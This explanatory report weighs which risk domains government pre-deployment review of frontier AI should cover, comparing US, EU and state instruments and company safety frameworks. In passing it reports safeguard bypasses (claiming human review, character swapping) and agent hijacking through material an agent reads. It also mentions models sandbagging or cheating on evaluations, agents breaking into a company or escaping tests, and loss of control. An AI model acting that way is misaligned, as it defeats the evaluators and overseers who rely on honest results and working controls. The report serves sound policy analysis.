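# Which risk domains should government pre-deployment review of frontier AI cover?

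## What a pre-deployment review does and why its list of risks matters

A pre-deployment review is a round of tests that a government body runs or commissions on an AI model before the developer releases it. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. One example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from the public in 2026 because, according to Cybersecurity Dive, it was alarmingly good at finding serious flaws in software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is responsible for the testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is responsible for it in Britain, but neither can forbid a release.

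No reviewer can test for every harm a general-purpose model might do, so reviewers work from a list of risk domains, which are classes of harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The list largely determines what they test for, and governments disagree about what belongs on it.

### How a review runs

The developer first lets the evaluators run the unreleased model. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a capable model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who has access. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and the company may suspend the account of a user who keeps asking. Evaluators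 want safeguards removed because a model that refuses a question about growing a pathogen scores the same as a model that does not know the answer. For its work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, UK AISI also had access to the companies' non-public tools and details of how their safeguards work.

Capability tests come next, and they need a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its member developers' practices, sets out several ways to test against a threat model. The quickest is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. A closer test targets bottlenecks, the missing skills that stop most would-be attackers. For instance, if experts believe that novices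 fail at laboratory work, evaluators check whether the model can help a novice complete a laboratory protocol. The most direct method is to simulate a large part of the attack, which is slow. Novices attempt the core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without it, and evaluators compare the two groups' success rates.

That comparison measures uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task above their chance with only the other tools available to them. Suppose 10 of 100 novices finish the sequence using textbooks and a search engine, and 30 of another 100 finish it when they also have the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that can answer every question on a virology exam may still give little uplift if a novice could do as well with a library.

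A number like this has no effect until someone sets a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which a law or policy calls for stronger safeguards, further review or delay. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example from developers' own safety policies, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Whether 20 points would meet that threshold depends largely on what "significantly" means.

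Evaluators also test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), CAISI found in earlier work with Anthropic that a user could bypass the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by swapping characters in the text, and Anthropic then fixed both flaws. A review needs to test both capabilities and safeguards because a dangerous capability may be tolerable if the safeguards hold, but probably not if a simple trick defeats them.

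Low scores can mislead even after a model's refusals have been removed. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. High scores can also mislead if a model cheats, and UK AISI published findings on cheating in evaluations in July 2026. Agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own, may make mistakes that can't be seen in the final answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that a flight can look correctly booked even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and that only the full record of its steps will show the mistake.

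The results then go to the developer and to other parts of government. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who may join the testing and regularly comment on it. The developer benefits by learning about specific flaws. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI credited its work with NIST for insights into two new vulnerabilities in its agent product. An attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computers that the agent could reach in a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's engineers thought the flaws were useless to an attacker until researchers combined them with a known technique for hijacking an agent through the material it reads.

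After a review, the release goes ahead as planned, goes ahead with changes, or is delayed. Anthropic's patches are an example of changes. The Trump administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026 before approving it, though CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision.

### The agreements behind the tests

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to submit models to it. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. All five companies have agreed to testing before release, and the terms also allow assessment after release and work in classified settings. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement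 gave no figure for how many evaluations had altered a release, which would be a better measure of their effect. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website without explanation.

In April, before the new agreements, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In between, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent director, and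 the head of NIST was filling in. According to two former officials cited in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November), the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in the article fear that politics will bias the findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

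AP's further claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too sweeping. The page for NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, after the reported order. The centre also assessed the cyber capabilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with UK AISI, and NIST has since announced a paper from the centre on handling incidents during training and evaluation. This record is consistent with a halt on reports about leading American models, which are the models a pre-deployment review mostly concerns.

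UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests them both before and after deployment, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how it shares its findings with companies to strengthen their safeguards. Its access also depends on cooperation, through a research partnership with Google DeepMind and memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. UK AISI says the memoranda include commitments to work with it.

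UK AISI is far larger than CAISI. AP gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. According to Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. That comparison counts half of a $10 million loan as CAISI funding. Transformer also observed that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may mean that CAISI's testing is less effective, but companies choose what goes into those documents, and CAISI has previously found serious flaws at both companies.

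### Testing, auditing and blocking

"Review" can refer to arrangements that bind developers to very different degrees. Under voluntary testing, the developer chooses whether to submit a model and may ignore the results. CAISI's agreements work this way, as does the framework in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which covers only cyber capabilities. The order gives agencies up to 30 days with a model before the model goes to organisations outside government, as iTnews reported, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance. Transformer concluded that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

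A mandatory audit means developers can't choose whether to be audited, but they may still be free to ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to carry out the auditor's recommendations. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker still. The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, but the promise is voluntary.

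If the government can block deployment, the developer cannot release a model until the government is satisfied. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes close to this. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model for 30 days, which the government could extend by another 30, and could generally deploy the model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The bill is in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an appetite for AI legislation,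 but what the legislation would look like is still unclear. One business group has already asked for government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

In practice, a government can block a model even if its review scheme is voluntary and gives it no power to do so. In 2026 the Commerce Department blocked Mythos and Fable by imposing export controls, a power unrelated to CAISI's agreements. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the test results had little influence on it. A government that blocks a model this way has no rule tying its decision to what the evaluators found.

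### What putting a domain on the list decides

The list of domains can determine which models the government reviews. Executive Order 14409 applies to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. It would not cover a model that could coach a novice through growing a pathogen but wrote poor attack code. It is unclear how often this would happen. The Frontier Model Forum points out that general abilities such as scientific understanding and mathematical reasoning correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields, so a model near the frontier in biology will usually be near it in cyber as well. The gap matters more for a model trained especially heavily on laboratory science. CAISI, whose stated focus includes biosecurity and chemical weapons, can still review such a model, but only if the developer has signed an agreement with it.

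The list also determines who must take part in the review. A cyber test needs people who can break into systems, and a biological test needs people who know which laboratory steps beginners tend to fail. Some of that knowledge is secret. Natasha Crampton, who heads responsible AI at Microsoft, has said that companies cannot carry out national security tests on their own, and Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms lack the security clearances to take government's place. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Each added domain may therefore bring in another agency with its own secrets and use up part of a testing period that could be as short as 30 days.

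The list of risks also affects which findings count. Suppose evaluators testing a model's cyber skills notice that it is also remarkably persuasive. If influence operations are not on the list, the evaluators have no threshold to compare the result with, perhaps no expert to interpret it, and no agreed consequence if it is alarming. They can still tell the developer, who may act on it. But under a scheme like Gottheimer's, where the review examines cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, a developer could fairly object to a delay on other grounds. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, made a related point about the May agreements: "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." He urged CAISI to publish what it tests for as well as whom it tests with, which would let developers know what might delay a release and outsiders see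 which risks nobody had checked.

### One version at one time

Even with a good list, a review covers only one version of a model at one time. Developers keep changing models after release and connecting them to new tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a new ability, such as operating a computer, may call for fresh assessment even when the model's benchmark scores look unremarkable. The flaws that OpenAI learned of through NIST gave access to the computers and accounts an agent was using, so a test of the same model answering questions in a chat window would have been unlikely to find them.

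Safeguards also face far more attempts to get past them from the public than a team of evaluators can make in a month. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, covertly tested four popular chatbots already on the market. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the safeguards on all four offered some resistance, but the investigators got past them all.

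One remedy is to repeat the review. UK AISI tests models after deployment as well as before, CAISI's agreements allow for it, and Gottheimer's bill would require a new review when a developer substantially modifies a covered model. Repeat reviews do little for an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to run or alter. Someone else can remove its safeguards or retrain it the day after the review ends, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

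## What existing laws, orders and company policies cover

Two presidential orders have set out which dangers of frontier AI the US government should look for. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. His own Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, covers only cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

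Lawmakers elsewhere have also drawn up lists, in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In Congress, five senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a federal review office in S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a set of principles that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published in October 2026. A further proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), has no named author, so it is weak evidence of what any lawmaker or party supports.

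Most of these documents don't create a government pre-deployment review. California's law, for example, requires developers to assess their own models and publish the results, but the state doesn't test the models itself. The documents' lists of risks are still worth comparing because each shows which dangers officials or lawmakers thought important enough to check for.

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | Risk domains | Severity threshold |
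|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; rescinded January 2025 | Yes, for reporting test results | CBRN; cyber; evasion of human control | "Serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| S. 5616 | December 2024; lapsed | Would have been | CBRN; cyber | No figure for harm; applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| CAISI's remit | June 2025 | No | Cyber; biosecurity; chemical weapons | "Demonstrable" national security risks |
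| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | No | Cyber; CBRNE | National security risks |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | CBRN; cyber; loss of control; harmful manipulation | "Systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | CBRN; cyberattacks and serious crimes by an unsupervised model; evasion of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
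| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | In force January 2027 | Yes | As in California | As in California |
| Executive Order 14409 and its August framework | June and August 2026 | No | Cyber | Classified |
| Cantwell's framework | October 2026 | Proposal for binding standards | Cyber; CBRN; loss of control; automated improvement and agents escaping tests | "Catastrophic harm" |
| American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk summarised it | November 2026 | Bill; would be | Cyber; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | "Serious" cyber threats |
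| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | November 2026 | Proposal for binding standards | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber; loss of control | Hazard levels that agencies would set |

Cyber is the only domain in every row. Biological and chemical weapons are in every row except Trump's order. Nuclear weapons are in eight of the eleven rows, and loss of control is in six. Only the EU requires developers to assess manipulation, and only the AI Action Plan includes explosives. The lists differ more than the table shows, because two lists can use the same heading to cover quite different things.

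### From three domains to one in Washington

Biden's list was part of his order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the type of model subject to its strictest duties. Such a model had to be broadly useful and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

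The Biden administration's definition gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The words "such as by" introduced the examples, so officials could have applied the definition to dangers not listed.

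The order's wording on human control was narrower than the usual idea of loss of control. If an agent ignored its instructions, openly accessed a system it had no permission to use, and kept acting too fast for its operators to stop it, that would be a loss of control. But it would not clearly match the order's example, because the agent hid nothing.

The order's definition covered models regardless of their safeguards, so a developer could not avoid the order by training its model to refuse dangerous requests. This fits the practice of testing models with their refusals removed. Developers of covered models had to send the government the results of their own adversarial tests, but the order did not assign the testing to the government.

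Biden's order required one department, the Energy Department, to develop its own tools to evaluate whether models could produce outputs that pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. The order's opening paragraphs mentioned fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers, but its definition of a dual-use model included none of these. Even under this order, the broadest American one, officials dealt with many of AI's harms by other means and kept a shorter list of dangerous capabilities.

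The list shrank again when the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The list no longer included loss of control or nuclear and radiological weapons. The centre also gained the task of looking for hidden flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. US officials therefore check whether a foreign model slants what it tells its users, which is a different question from whether an American model could help someone run an influence operation.

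A month later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which restored the missing weapons and added explosives. It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with agencies that have expertise in cyber and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) threats. The plan doesn't explain why it includes explosives. CBRNE is a standard acronym among soldiers and emergency planners, so the White House may have used it because it was familiar, not because it judged that frontier models make bombings more likely.

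Executive Order 14409 then created a review process for cyber risks alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order's other tasks include securing federal computer systems, setting up a clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities, hiring cybersecurity specialists and prosecuting cybercrime that AI makes easier. The review probably covers only cyber because it is part of a cybersecurity order, not because the government decided that biological weapons matter less. CAISI can still test for biological risks under its separate agreements, though no order directs it to do so on a set timetable.

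The Research Service sees a wider shift in the administration's approach from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. Federal policy still addresses control, however. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for national security that requires agencies to ensure the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This protects the government as a customer, but it doesn't require anyone to check for the same properties in a model that the public will use.

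### The secret framework of August 2026

The order did not define its most important term, "covered frontier model". It gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to develop a voluntary framework for giving the government early access and a classified benchmarking process to determine whether a model's cyber capabilities were strong enough for the term to apply. The National Security Agency led this work, with other cyber and defence officials. Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) that, according to a White House official, the framework was complete by the deadline and talks about next steps were under way.

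The framework is unpublished, but the order and the official's description both make clear that its tests measure offensive cyber capabilities. A benchmark for these might measure whether a model can find a flaw in a program, turn that flaw into a working attack, or break into a whole network with no human help. A model could do well on one of these and poorly on another, and outsiders cannot tell which would bring a model under review.

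Officials have decent reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train a model on published questions until its score meant little, and a detailed list of the skills officials fear most would also interest attackers. These reasons are much weaker for the general scope of the tests. Officials could publish the kinds of attack they test for, and roughly describe the level of skill that worries them, without releasing any test questions.

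Secrecy also makes the order's weaknesses harder to see. The Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to identify the risks. Journalists can find out whether a developer has declined, but nobody outside the government and the participating companies can easily check whether the criteria are too narrow.

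The administration's most recent step, in December 2026, was looser than a review but touched on more domains. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also announce plans for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". CNA left out the words that identify those areas, which Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quoted as "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". Sputnik's version otherwise matches CNA's.

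Those controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". This risk is closer to loss of control than to ordinary cybersecurity, because a model could gain access without a human attacker. The accord therefore adds a third concern to federal policy without listing it as a domain. The accord is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, and it relies on the companies and their auditors to do the checking.

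### Europe's four risks

The European Commission published its Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its duties under the Act. The code's safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill and state laws.

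Signatories must assess every such model for four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A developer sends its assessment to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market, but does not need to wait for the office's approval.

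The Code's definitions are broader than those in Biden's order in two ways. On weapons, the Code covers models that lower the barriers for malicious actors and models that increase the impact such actors could achieve. The example in Biden's order concerned help for non-experts, so a model that helped a trained microbiologist make a pathogen more dangerous would fit the Code's wording better. On loss of control, the Code covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not the model deceives anyone.

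The Code's most distinctive entry is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The definition leaves out a single false answer in a chat, and would generally leave out a model that is merely good at writing advertisements.

### State laws and the counting of deaths

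California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing, "with no meaningful human oversight", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

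That last condition makes California's cyber domain much narrower than the federal one. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware, directs each step itself, and causes $2 billion of damage to hospitals. The damage is large enough, but the case would fall outside California's definition because the model acted under human supervision. Federal officials testing offensive cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409 would still be interested in that model. A model that carried out a huge theft by itself without hacking anything could meet California's definition but fall outside the federal list.

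The law also contains something close to the idea of uplift. Information that a model provides doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, so repeating a chemistry textbook doesn't count. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a model that gathers scattered public facts into a plan a beginner could follow, because the plan itself may not be public.

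SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths is easier to apply after a disaster than before a release. Evaluators can't test for deaths directly, so they have to estimate how a test score translates into a chance of mass casualties. The threshold does help determine which cases are out of scope. A model that could help someone injure five people in a street attack is dangerous, but SB 53 leaves it to other laws.

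The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered harms to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, a different threshold from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. This gives large developers one standard for two important states, which is a sensible reason to copy. Neither law requires the state to test models before release or specifies how developers should turn a test result into an estimate of deaths.

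### Bills and proposals in Congress

Most proposals in Congress would cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cyber risks, and several would go further. Romney's bill, S. 5616, which lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, would have created an office to review models before deployment and oversee CBRN and cyber risks. The office's staff would have needed expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and eight agencies would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more.

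The bill used its list differently from Executive Order 14409. A broadly capable model would have come under review if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and people in the United States could use it, even if nobody had first shown that it was good at biology or hacking. The bill would therefore have covered a model strong in biology but weak in cyber, which the order could miss.

However, a threshold based on computing power misses small specialised models. The bill covered models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or cyber only above the same 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order had used a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The senators instead told the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on CBRN and cyber capabilities. The office could also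 study "unforeseen challenges and risks" and report them to Congress, but they would not automatically be added to the review.

Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would create the strictest review of any current bill, and the Commerce Department would write the rules. MeriTalk's summary of what the reviews would cover does not include nuclear weapons. It also leaves out loss of control, even though the sponsors announced the bill in September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test.

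Cantwell's framework covers that gap. She would have NIST set standards for cyberattacks, CBRN threats, loss of human control, "automated improvement" and autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments. Systems that can improve themselves in ways that may bypass safety controls would face heavier review. Developers could release a covered model only after an independent audit confirmed it met the standards. She also proposes separate standards for open-source models, which most of the other lists don't mention.

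Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their successors with little human help, and that auditors would check the disclosures. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two representatives' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

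A group of Senate negotiators may produce a list of risks that starts with weapons. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a duty of care for developers and a power to block unsafe models. In a social media post, Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Trump's order, by contrast, covers cyber risks but not weapons. Cruz's description is not a legal definition, however, and the negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote in September.

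The unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is one of the few proposals to state what it would exclude. It would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear sites and on laboratory biosafety levels. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, but only on national security, not on "content moderation" or business decisions. This exclusion probably rules out most testing for influence operations, since that testing would require officials to judge what people may be persuaded to believe. An examiner could still argue that a foreign government's covert campaign is a national security matter.

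The proposed AI Civil Rights Act of 2025, which the Congressional Research Service gives as an example of mandatory pre-deployment evaluation, is mainly about discrimination by algorithms. Its supporters might reasonably object to a review that checks for a rare catastrophe but ignores a harm people already suffer. One answer is that biased decisions depend heavily on where a company uses a model, so a regulator of lending or hiring may be able to test for them better than a body that examines the model alone.

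Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, but says divided government will probably make their scope and timing uncertain. AP also reports that Trump dislikes anything that could hold back the industry.

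### What companies test for

Companies began writing their own lists before most of these laws existed. Twelve of them published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A typical framework covers a few risk domains, describes a capability threshold for each, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches that threshold.

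Company policies commonly cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and usually some form of autonomy. Microsoft's 2025 policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Amazon's 2025 policy covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and limited these categories to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. Meta's framework from early 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its policy, while Google DeepMind added it.

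A company may act on a risk even if its policy sets no formal threshold for it. Anthropic's 2025 policy had formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, while cyber operations were still a subject for investigation. But in 2026 the company held back Mythos because of the model's cyber skills. A developer can respond to an unlisted danger more easily than a government body can, because it needs no legal authority to delay its own product.

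Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily and can still rewrite them. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that writes a demanding threshold therefore takes on a legal duty that a vaguer rival avoids, which may discourage companies from being precise.

### Copying among the lists

Eleven government lists and a dozen company frameworks cover much the same risks, but some of this agreement comes from copying. The clearest case is New York's amended law, which took its definition of catastrophic risk from California's. The two laws together are therefore little more evidence for including CBRN weapons than one would be.

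Romney's bill, S. 5616, also narrows what testing would cover. Executive Order 14110 defined red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as a search for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations and risks of misuse. The bill uses nearly the same sentence, including the quoted phrase, but it drops "discriminatory" and confines the search to CBRN and cyber risks. The senators also left evasion of human control out of the bill's purposes.

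Deletions from a copied list are better evidence of a drafter's views than the items kept, because a drafter may copy an item without considering whether it belongs but has to notice an item to remove it. The senators kept radiological weapons and removed loss of control in a bill otherwise close to Biden's order. The removal is better evidence that they disagreed with the order than the retention is that they agreed with it.

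The company lists are not independent either. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the drafters of the EU Code consulted developers while writing it. Regulators have borrowed categories that companies already used, and companies have adjusted their frameworks to fit new rules. People in the field also read the same papers and attend the same meetings.

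The shared domains could still be right, since drafters may have checked the list and agreed with it before copying it. A common vocabulary also spares developers from running slightly different tests for each government. But repetition alone isn't enough to show that explosives belong with nuclear weapons, or that American law should leave out manipulation.

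## Tests for putting a domain on the list

Drafters who don't want to copy an existing list need tests that a candidate domain can pass or fail. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, contains five, which OpenAI says it drew up partly from Meta's framework. OpenAI tracks a capability closely, measuring it before each major release, only if the risk is:

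- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: evaluators have, or could build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new: nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available in, for example, 2021;
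- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five tests. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not, so OpenAI made them a "research category", which it studies without formal thresholds.

The 2025 version still seems to be in force. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest danger levels in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still reports results under the same three categories.

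A government can borrow these criteria, but OpenAI wrote them for a company that controls its models from the start of training. Government reviewers are outsiders who see a model late in its development, so they also need to ask whether release is the point at which someone can prevent the harm, and whether the government knows something the developer doesn't.

### Severity

A contagious pathogen easily passes the severity test. OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as those in the top class on the US government's list could cause millions of deaths. Using a model to write fake rental advertisements fails the test because, although the victims lose money, banks, police and courts already deal with that kind of loss.

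Many intermediate cases depend on where the government sets the threshold. A poisoning that killed 200 people would fall short of OpenAI's "thousands" but pass California's threshold of 50. OpenAI now uses both figures, because its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, includes the lower one. A high threshold has little downside for OpenAI because its other safety policies cover lesser harms. A government should check that another agency handles the harms its own threshold excludes.

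A government that sets a severity threshold also has to decide whether to add up small harms. Ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each cost $2 billion, but none would meet a threshold of $1 billion per incident. Adding them up makes sense for a pre-deployment review because releasing one model could make all of them possible. Fraud might still fail other tests for the list, even if its total cost meets the threshold.

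### Uplift over existing tools

OpenAI asks whether people could already cause the harm "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost", and a harm passes the test if they could not. A known biological weapon made by a beginner clearly passes if the beginner could make it only with a model's help. A single phishing email, which tricks someone into giving up a password, fails because any competent criminal could already write one in 2021. A hundred thousand emails, each tailored to its recipient, might pass on cost and scale even though no individual email is new.

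The measured increase in risk depends on the date of the baseline. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 5% of the time with 2021 tools, and each new model adds three percentage points. After five models the rate is 20%. Evaluators who compare each model only with the previous one never see a rise of more than three points, while those who keep 2021 tools as the baseline see the full 15-point increase.

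A fixed baseline is less useful for deciding what to do about a particular model. If an open-weight model already gives attackers the same help, holding back the next model may prevent very little harm. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies and warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. It would be safer to choose domains using the fixed baseline, and to consider rivals' models only when deciding how to respond to a result.

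### A plausible path from capability to harm

The path to harm is easy to describe for cyberattacks. A model finds an unknown flaw in common software and writes code to exploit it. An attacker then runs the code on a hospital's network and locks the patient records. Evaluators can test the model's contribution to each step.

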